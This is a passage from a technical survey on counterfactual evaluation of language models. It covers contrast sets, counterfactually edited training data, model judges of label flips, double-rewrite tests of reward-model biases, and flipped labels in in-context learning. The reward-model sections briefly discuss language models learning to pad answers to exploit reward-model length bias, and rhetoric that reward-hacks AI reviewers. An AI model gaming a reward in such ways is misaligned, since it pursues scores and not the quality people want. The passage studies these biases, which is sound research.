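| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what a text refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | | |
| Sentences about photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | | |
| Calculating from a paragraph (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | | |

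Across all ten data sets, the models lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points on the edited examples. The human scores show whether editing made the examples harder in general. On film reviews, people lost 0.4 points and BERT lost 9.6, so greater difficulty explains very little of BERT's drop. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions could account for nearly half of the model's drop. The people tested were members of the research team who had not written the edits. Some of them answered only about 100 examples of each kind, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

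For film reviews, we can also use the scores to work out how often BERT changed its prediction. Each set has one edit and the task has two labels, so BERT kept its prediction whenever it was right on exactly one of the two versions. The three scores imply that it was wrong on both versions of almost no pairs, so it kept its prediction on about 22% of pairs. On about 16% of all pairs, it was right before the edit and wrong after it, which is the obstinate error.

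Consistency is hard to compare between data sets because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a larger set of edits. BoolQ has nearly five edits per set. If errors were independent, a model with the accuracies in the table would get every example right in only about 17% of these sets. The actual figure was 59.0%, so the errors were concentrated in certain sets.

The score was most revealing for parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence are linked. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". On pairs like this, one parser had a consistency of 17.3%, below the 25% expected from choosing at random between two plausible links. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser almost always made the same choice for a given combination of words, regardless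 of the rest of the phrase.

They also point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can write every relevant edit. The models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores can't be used to judge how well current language models would do.

### Adding noise to the edited words

If workers change only what is necessary, the words they change should be the ones that determine the label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by replacing either the words that workers had edited or all the other words with random ones. They changed only the training texts, so the experiment measures what a classifier learns when certain words are unavailable, not which words an existing classifier relies on.

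Their prediction comes from a simple linear model. Let $x_1$ be a relevant feature, such as the strength of praise, and $x_2$ an irrelevant one, such as the genre. Both depend on a common cause, but only $x_1$ affects the label, through $y = a x_1 + \text{noise}$. If a researcher can measure $x_1$ perfectly, a linear regression gives it a weight of $a$ and gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. Now suppose the measurement of $x_1$ has an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the common cause affects both features equally and every other source of variation has a variance of 1, the weights become

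$$w_1 = \frac{3a}{3 + 2\sigma^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{a\sigma^2}{3 + 2\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 3$, each feature gets a weight of $a/3$. The regression uses the genre because genre helps recover what the measurement error has hidden. The weight on genre causes mistakes where genre and opinion are linked differently or not at all. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited text represents the text's meaning imperfectly, and that this acts like measurement error.

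Noise in the edited words should therefore do more harm on outside data than on data from the original source. Noise in the other words should do relatively little harm on outside data and might even help. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for classifiers trained on the 1,700 original film reviews.

| Classifier | Edited words replaced: film reviews | Edited words replaced: Yelp | Other words replaced: film reviews | Other words replaced: Yelp |
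|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM's results fit the prediction well. Both kinds of noise lowered its accuracy by about the same amount on film reviews, but only noise in the edited words lowered it on Yelp. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp with either kind of noise, but less than half as much when the noise was in the other words. Replacing the edited words did more harm on Yelp even though they make up the smaller part of most reviews.

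For inference, the difference in how much text was replaced runs the other way. Replacing the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing the rest lowered it to 70.8%. But the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of those pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so part of the larger fall may come from replacing more of the text.

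Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment with words that automatic importance methods selected, and the results did not follow the predicted pattern. Human editors had apparently found something that those methods did not identify.

### Edits that cover only some of what matters

The smallest edit that changes the correct label usually leaves other relevant words unchanged. In the 2019 study, two workers revised each review independently, and only 25.5% of the places that either changed were changed by both. Most reviews could evidently be reversed in several ways.

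Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that training on such edits can teach a classifier to ignore words that matter. In their example, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are "eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction, and a classifier trained on such pairs can get them all right by comparing verbs. It would then miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children. The number matters as much as the verb, but the editors didn't change it, so it appears with both labels and looks as irrelevant as "horror" in a film review.

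A linear model shows how costly this can be. Suppose that the useful features have a total squared strength of 1, that a shortcut is equally strong in training, and that the shortcut has no link to the label in the test data. Let $m$ be the share of the useful strength that the edits cover, and measure error as the average squared difference from an ideal classifier that ignores the shortcut. Then

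$$\text{error with edits} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}, \qquad \text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Edits that cover everything remove the error completely. Edits that cover less than half of the useful strength do worse than no edits at all, because the classifier loses more useful evidence than the removal of the shortcut is worth. (Joshi and He's appendix puts the threshold at about 77%, but its calculation leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited useful features.)

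They found the same problem in the revised SNLI pairs. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited versions of one type. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
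| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each type of edit raised accuracy on that type and lowered it on the others. The negation test has only 80 examples, so those figures are rough. The harm also depends on the proportion of edits in the training data. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples and only a tenth of them were edits, training on insertions no longer lowered accuracy on the other types.

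Edits can also strengthen a shortcut, such as the link between negation and contradiction. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was higher in the revised data than in the original SNLI pairs. Joshi and He tested the effect on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, where accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the revised data.

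The same gap affects edits used as a test. If every edit in a test set inserts a negation, a model can pass by detecting negations and ignoring everything else. A test therefore needs varied edits, and its results are more informative when researchers report each type of edit separately. On DROP, for instance, Gardner and colleagues found that the model scored 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step but 47.3 on questions that changed the order of events.

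Researchers have tried to make edits more varied. *CORE* (2022) reports that people use negation and antonyms less often if they first see related sentences from other texts. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model make larger and looser edits, which sometimes worked better as training data than human edits. In a test, however, larger edits make it harder to tell which change the model responded to.

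### Who decides the new label

Someone has to decide the new label for each label-changing edit. If they choose the wrong one, the test counts correct predictions as errors.

For the film reviews, Kaushik and colleagues gave workers the target label, then read every revision themselves and rejected about 2%. For inference, where the labels are harder to judge, three other workers checked each revised pair. The researchers settled disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data. Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits, then tested whether other experts gave the same answers.

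Automatic methods often don't check that the new label is correct. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* describes replacing words that probably determine the label with their antonyms, then assigning the opposite label by rule. The rule fails when another part of the text determines the label. Changing "good" to "bad" in "a good actor in a dreadful film" leaves the text negative, but the rule would label it positive.

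Researchers now often have one language model write the edits and another judge whether the label has changed. *Truth or Twist?* compared 15 judges on edits by five Qwen and Llama models. It measured the "label flip rate", the share of edits to which a judge gives a label other than the original correct one. This rate describes the edits, unlike the flip rate of a classifier under test. For comparison, 90 people labelled samples of 45 edits for each generator and data set. The table shows the rates for edits that Qwen2.5-14B wrote under one of two prompting methods.

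| Judge | Relation to the generator | News topics | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 57.8% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 68.9% | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Same design, trained on another model's output | 63.8% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| BERT | Unrelated, fine-tuned on the task | 26.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Phi4-14B | Unrelated, not fine-tuned | 71.1% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
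| People | | 84.4% | 57.8% | 100% |

Depending on the judge, the news result ranges from about a quarter of edits to nearly three quarters. Across all generators, unrelated judges without fine-tuning agreed best with people. Their results were the closest to people's about 2.2 times as often as they were the furthest, while the ratio for fine-tuned unrelated judges was 0.5. A judge's skill at the task was a poor guide to how well it agreed with people. BERT had an F1 score of 95.1 on ordinary news articles and Phi4 had 80.5, yet BERT's judgements of the edits were much further from people's than Phi4's were.

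Every judge in the table overestimated how many film reviews had changed label. According to the human raters, 42% of those edits had failed to change it. If a researcher used the edited reviews as a test and assumed that every label had flipped, a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong 42% of the time.

The human figures have problems too. People reported a changed label for every sampled inference edit, across all five generators and both ways of prompting. An appendix to the study suggests that inserted keywords may have swayed them. Some edits have no clear label. In an edit meant to turn a baseball report into business news, a model wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and that his team had ended a losing streak in the stock market. The edited text still names two baseball teams and gives a score.

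The label flip rate is also a weak measure because any label except the original counts as a success. With four news topics, a judge choosing labels at random would give a flip rate of 75%, close to Phi4's. A stricter score would count an edit only if the judge chose the intended label without being shown it.

### Whether the text causes the label

Replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" in a review should change the predicted star rating. If the label is instead the number of readers who found the review helpful, the prediction should arguably stay the same.

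Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use such cases to show that it matters whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the helpfulness label. A star rating reflects an opinion the reviewer already had when writing, so the label causes the text. The label also causes the text in SNLI, because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label.

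The requirement for a single edited example is the same in both cases. If $Z$ is something that should not matter, and $X(z)$ is the text that would have arisen with $Z$ set to $z$, then the prediction should satisfy $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. Researchers often can't produce these alternative texts, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what the requirement implies for ordinary data. Here the two cases differ:

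- If the label causes the text, predictions should be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same correct label.
- If the text causes the label, and $Z$ and the label are linked only because they share a common cause, predictions should be independent of $Z$ overall.

Suppose 70% of comedy reviews and 30% of horror reviews are positive. A classifier that identifies opinions perfectly and ignores genre will predict "positive" at those same rates. Its predictions are therefore correlated with genre, and forcing the two rates to be equal would make it less accurate. Among positive reviews, however, it predicts "positive" equally often for both genres.

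Suppose that book reviews tend to be positive and that book buyers are generous in voting reviews helpful. A classifier that predicts helpfulness only from how informative a review is should give positive and negative reviews similar scores overall. Among reviews voted helpful, though, the negative ones benefited less from generous voting, so they had to be more informative to earn their votes. The classifier will score them higher, and a researcher who compared only reviews with the same label would wrongly conclude that it relied on sentiment.

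The second condition assumes that informativeness is unrelated to sentiment, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail. The rule also changes if data selection creates the link. For example, if a data set leaves out most unhelpful positive reviews, the comparison within each label can be right even though the text causes the label.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then tested it with edits. In one experiment, they attached extra letters to "the" and "a" to link these words to a review's star rating. When they switched the altered words in the test reviews, the penalty that matched the causal direction reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best and also lowered accuracy.

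In another experiment, BERT had to predict whether a product was in the clothing category. A product's category affects what reviewers write, but replacing positive adjectives with negative ones should not change the prediction. Training with the mismatched penalty made BERT more sensitive to these replacements than training without a penalty. Even the matching condition can't replace an edit test, because it concerns the overall distribution of predictions, and a classifier can satisfy it while still changing its prediction when an individual review is edited.

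## Correcting for imperfect rewrites in tests of reward models

Changing a few words can turn a positive film review into a negative one, but making a text longer or more formal usually means rewriting most of it, which changes other features too. This is a problem for tests of reward models, which developers use to train chatbots.

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives the answer a score, $R(x,y)$. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after people have chosen the one they prefer. In the most common design, known as a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

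$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model scores answers higher just for being longer, the language model will learn to pad its answers.

### Why comparing long and short answers misleads

The simplest way to test whether a reward model rewards length is to sort existing answers into long and short ones and compare their average scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference the naive estimate. This estimate is misleading because long answers tend to differ from short ones in other ways. If long answers are usually more helpful, a reward model that responds only to helpfulness will appear to reward length. Collecting more answers does not solve this, because length and helpfulness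 will still be correlated in the larger sample.

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter but "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o also corrected typos, removed formatting code from film reviews, and tended towards tidy layouts and a slightly formal tone. For example, one short answer asked when someone had last "compared an Orc IRL to WoW". In the longer version, "IRL" became "in real life" and "WoW" became "World of Warcraft". The difference in score between these versions therefore combines the effects of adding length and removing slang.

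### Rewriting the rewrite

To correct for this, Reber and colleagues rewrite every answer twice. GPT-4o lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result. They compare the long rewrite with the new short version rather than with the original, so that both texts have features typical of GPT-4o's writing.

Let $W$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Let $Z$ stand for features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for features that it may alter, such as typos. The correction relies on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum in which the alterable features have their own term:

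$$R = g(W, Z) + h(\xi)$$

The other is that each rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, whatever the text was like before and whether GPT-4o is lengthening or shortening it. For an answer that starts short, with $\xi'$ for the first rewrite and $\xi''$ for the second, the two possible comparisons are

$$\text{single rewrite:}\quad R(\text{long rewrite}) - R(\text{original}) = \left[g(1,Z)-g(0,Z)\right] + \left[h(\xi')-h(\xi)\right]$$

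$$\text{double rewrite:}\quad R(\text{long rewrite}) - R(\text{short again}) = \left[g(1,Z)-g(0,Z)\right] + \left[h(\xi')-h(\xi'')\right]$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of length. In the single-rewrite comparison, the right-hand bracket is the gain from tidying, and averaging over more answers does not remove it. In the double-rewrite comparison, the right-hand bracket averages to zero because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution.

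Suppose, with invented scores, that a reward model deducts 0.5 points for length and adds 2 points when GPT-4o tidies a careless answer.

| Original | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.0 | 5.5 (long) | 6.0 (short) | 5.5 − 4.0 = +1.5 | 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5 |
| Long | 3.5 | 6.0 (short) | 5.5 (long) | 3.5 − 6.0 = −2.5 | 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5 |

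For short originals, the single-rewrite estimate has the wrong sign. For long originals, it greatly exaggerates the penalty for length, because the tidying benefits the short version. These errors cancel if half the answers start short and all are equally careless. If 80% start short, the average estimate is $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 2.5 = +0.7$, and the model appears to reward length. The double-rewrite estimate is −0.5 in every case.

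The sign can also reverse with real scores. One answer in ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from an online forum, is about why people shake their limbs after stretching. The reward model ArmoRM gave the original 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. Length appears to raise the score by 0.013 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but to lower it by 0.011 when it is compared with the shortened version. For eight more randomly selected ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues print, the apparent benefit of length averages 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double one, and the sign differs for three of them. These are too few answers to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how much the choice of comparison can affect the result.

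### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a typical reward model, so Reber and colleagues also built tests in which they had good reason to expect a particular result. One tested the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give an estimated vowel effect of −2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

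The correction works even when GPT-4o leaves some typos unfixed. In another review, it corrected only the opening sentence. The remaining typos appeared in both rewrites, so they did not affect the comparison.

Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since the length of a review should hardly affect whether it counts as positive. The researchers drew samples of about 9,100 film reviews, strengthening the link between length and sentiment from one sample to the next until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the link strengthened, the naive estimate changed greatly. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero throughout, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and the double-rewrite estimate did not.

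### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then measured how length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment affect the scores given by FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, ArmoRM and a model from NCSOFT. The naive estimates were much larger than the corrected ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. NCSOFT built its model to reduce several biases in FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, including length bias. By the corrected estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias reported in reward models may come from naive evaluation.

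This comparison alone does not show how much the second rewrite contributed, because a single rewrite already removes the link between length and helpfulness in the data. However, Reber and colleagues found significant differences between single- and double-rewrite estimates for all four attributes. The second rewrite is also cheap, since producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

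### When the errors do not cancel

The correction fails if lengthening and shortening introduce different errors. Suppose that, in the invented example, shortening still adds 2 points through tidying but lengthening adds 2.8, perhaps because GPT-4o puts more headings into long texts. The long rewrite then scores 6.3 and the short one 6.0, so the model appears to reward length by 0.3 points when it really deducts 0.5. In general, the double-rewrite estimate is off by

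$$E\left[h(\xi) \mid \text{lengthening}\right] - E\left[h(\xi) \mid \text{shortening}\right]$$

The error is the same for answers that start short and answers that start long, so averaging over both does not remove it.

There is some evidence that it matters whether a rewrite adds or removes an attribute. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), language models rated rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. When the rewriting model received only an instruction to rewrite, GPT-5-mini's ratings averaged 9.38 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. A procedure that guides the rewrite with evidence narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing.

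The tests with a known answer would probably not have detected this problem. Making a review start with a vowel and making it start with a consonant are similar edits, so there is little reason to expect their errors to differ. Lengthening and shortening are less alike, but the sentiment classifier in that test may not respond to tidiness. A stable estimate does not rule out the problem either, because an error that depends only on the direction of the edit stays the same when the mix of answers changes.

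Some rewrites also destroy information. HelpSteer is a set of answers that people have rated for helpfulness. One of them explained the treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164 on ArmoRM. GPT-4o's unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o offered to help if the user gave more details, and the score fell to 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate for this answer is therefore −0.007, which would suggest that helpfulness slightly lowers ArmoRM's score, but the second rewrite was no more helpful than the first.

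Other examples show the same problem. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen HelpSteer answers for this attribute, seven of which started out helpful. For those seven, the apparent benefit of helpfulness averages 0.038 with a single rewrite and almost exactly zero with a double rewrite. Some of the gap between the naive and corrected estimates may therefore come from rewrites that failed to restore helpfulness. Shortening an answer can cause the same problem, since GPT-4o may not be able to put back the details it removed.

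An attribute may also have no clear meaning for a particular text. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the final question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by reading samples and recommend revising the instructions until the rewrites look right.

Even if all the errors cancel, the double-rewrite estimate measures an attribute's effect in text that rewriting has tidied. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores only when they are well formatted. The effects of length and formatting are then not additive, and the estimate would overstate the effect of length on the scores of poorly formatted answers.

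### "Longer" is not one change

An answer can become longer through repetition, extra examples, more cautious wording or new facts. A reward model may respond differently to each, so length has no single effect to measure. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this point about edits to prompts in general. For example, changing a patient's gender in a medical question means choosing particular words, and the model may respond to the wording as well as the gender. The paper's remedies include specifying the edit more narrowly and checking that the effect is stable across several versions. It also uses harmless changes to the text as a matched control for the targeted edit.

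Two studies show how much the definition of length bias can vary. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains technical vocabulary, a recommended daily duration and a claim about stress hormones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make correct solutions to school mathematics problems more verbose, raising their average length from 171 to 477 words without changing what they were supposed to prove. People might reasonably prefer the longer sentence about exercise but not the longer solutions.

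Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models still preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one when the correct one was verbose. An older model preferred the correct solution more often when it was verbose, which is the familiar length bias. Several newer models preferred it less often, and Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the length bias had overcorrected.

### Whether recent tests control for rewriting errors

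Fein and colleagues compare results for original and rewritten solutions, so the differences they find may be partly due to the rewriting. The same model wrote both versions, which probably limits differences in style, but if it made a mistake while expanding a solution, a lower score would be justified. Their test of expressed uncertainty avoids this problem because it adds a fixed phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and leaves the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the phrase was added to the correct answer.

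Bharadwaj and colleagues do use the double rewrite. They tested four reward models and three language-model judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Because a preference for a feature is not necessarily a fault, they also asked people to choose between the two versions of 100 answers for each feature. The models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked it too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The language-model judges chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%.

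The researchers traced some of these preferences to training data. When only one of two answers used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. As with the cues in UNMASK, such an imbalance does not show that a model relies on the feature, so the edited pairs are still needed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by training the models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had gained an unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected answer in these pairs but not the preferred one, so the models could also have learned to give lower scores to GPT-4o's style. The double-rewrite test would not detect this, since both versions have that style.

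In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) define their test as a comparison between two rewrites, one with the attribute and one without. To save money, they generally used the original answer as the version without it. They tried to limit off-target changes by asking for minimal edits and using rewriting models from three companies. Using several models guards against the quirks of any one model but not against habits they all share, and the researchers acknowledge that off-target changes may remain.

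Some of their effects are large enough that tidying is an unlikely explanation. Adding invented details to answers about fictitious events raised the score from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that a person would prefer the altered answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judgement, preferred it only 15.6% of the time. Triple spaces between words raised the score by 0.41 points in one round of the search, an effect small enough that it could partly come from other edits. Inserting the spaces with a short program would settle this, because nothing else in the text would change.

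Several tests of language-model judges use programs or fixed templates to make their edits. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) adds four of its seven biases this way, so the body of the answer stays identical. A language model writes the other three, and the only safeguard described for these is a check that people saw no measurable change in quality. People may not notice changes that affect a judge's score. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds spelling and punctuation errors by rule, which prevents a rewriter from improving the text. However, it assumes that the errors leave the meaning intact, without checking each case.

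In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) correct the estimate statistically instead of rewriting the text again. They separate the edited feature from the rest of the text's content.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of automated peer review, shows how misleading it can be to compare a rewrite with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote scientific papers to present their novelty more negatively or more positively, and five language models reviewed them. The table gives the average change in score for papers that each reviewer had originally rated 3.

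| Reviewer | Negative rewrite | Positive rewrite | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | +0.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.89 | +1.04 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.26 | +1.00 | +0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.54 | +0.39 | −0.15 |
| Sonnet 5 | +0.05 | +0.38 | +0.33 |

Every reviewer gave higher scores after the negative rewrite than before it. Claude may have improved the writing in general. Regression to the mean is another likely cause, because reviewers' scores vary by chance and papers chosen for a low first score tend to score higher the next time. Papers first rated 8 or higher often lost points, even after rewrites meant to favour them, which fits this explanation. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, as the last column does, removes both effects if they are equally strong on each side, so only that column estimates the effect of presentation. For GPT-5.5, this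 estimate has the opposite sign from the 0.39 gain after the positive rewrite.

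## Flipping the labels of examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a classification task from labelled examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth review without a label. The model's next word is its prediction for the ninth review.

A correct prediction could come from the way the examples pair reviews with labels, or from what the model learned about the word "positive" in training. In the second case, the examples only indicate the task. Flipping the labels on the examples, without changing the ninth review or the model, distinguishes between these explanations.

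### Random labels and flipped labels

Researchers change the labels in two main ways. They can draw each example's label at random, so that the pairing of reviews and labels carries no information, or flip every label, which creates a new rule that the model could apply to the ninth review.

The table shows what two extreme models should score on a two-label task if both are right 90% of the time with correct labels. In the first three rows, the right answer is the usual label. In the last row, meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" consistently replace the labels, and the right answer is the word that the examples pair with the kind of review being classified.

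| Labels on the examples | Model that ignores the pairing | Model that follows the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | About 50% |
| All flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Meaningless words | 50% | 90% |

A score near 50% with flipped labels is hard to interpret, because the model may be following the new rule half the time, guessing, or giving the same answer to everything. In studies that also flip the test labels, a high score means that the model followed the examples.

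### Why random labels cost so little

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets. Each prompt had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

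Other changes to the examples often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups tested. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing what the texts look like, which labels are possible and how to format an answer.

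The small effect of random labels is limited evidence that models ignore how inputs are paired with labels. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are correct, so the examples don't give the model a consistent alternative to what it learned in training. Several of the models also did little better than chance on many data sets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

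Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every example had a wrong label. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, far less than it would have lost by following the wrong labels, and it still did better than with no examples.

### Large models and consistently flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a growing share of the examples in a prompt, from none to all. They tested models from OpenAI and Google on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per label. When they flipped every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so the actual drop was 84% of the drop from a full reversal. The accuracy of Google's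 PaLM fell as low as 31%, while that of small models changed little and often stayed above 50%.

Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meanings of labels emerges as models get larger. The best support comes from the PaLM models, which had the same training data and differed only in size. The OpenAI results are less clear. The original GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, yet its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. They class it as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes the claim about size partly circular. The task also matters, since even small models tended to follow the flipped labels when separating subjective from objective sentences.

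*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same pattern in other model families but describes the flipped labels as noise, which affects larger models more. Following the labels in the prompt is useful when the examples define the task, but it leads to errors when the examples contain mistakes.

### Why the two results are compatible

The largest model that Min and colleagues tested was the original GPT-3, which did not follow flipped labels in the later study either. They also used random labels rather than flipped ones, and even a model that can learn a new rule may disregard random labels because they follow no rule.

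Suppose there are only two possibilities: the labels have their usual meanings, or someone has swapped them. In either case, each label fits the rule with a probability of 90%. If $r$ labels are right by the usual meanings and $w$ are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{usual} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{swapped} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{usual})}{P(\text{swapped})} \times 9^{\,r-w}$$

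Suppose the usual meanings start out a million times more likely than the flipped ones. With 16 random labels, $r - w$ is between −4 and 4 about 79% of the time, so the labels usually change the odds by a factor of at most $9^4$, or about 6,600, which is far too small to reverse them. Seven consistently flipped examples are enough to reverse them. The same model could therefore ignore random labels and follow flipped ones. Language models may not calculate this way, but the example shows that the two findings do not conflict.

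### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Developers often train a language model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, which is called instruction tuning. Wei, Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even with every label flipped. But Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning which label goes with which input, but increased their reliance on the label words' usual meanings even more.

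Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to reverse this. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 data sets, without instructions and with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, so the model had to learn each task from the examples in the prompt.

The tuned models were tested on tasks that were not in the training data. With flipped labels, the share of answers that followed the examples rose by 26.5 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion. Even after these large gains, the average was not significantly better than guessing. The tuning mostly stopped the models from giving the usual answer, and they reliably reversed their answers only on some data sets.

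It also lowered the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the largest model's rose from 82.2% to 84.4%. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports that further training helps. On the task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the start, models that relied on the prompt alone did badly when "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, and fine-tuned models did much better.

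### "Semantic Anchors" and a score that is always zero

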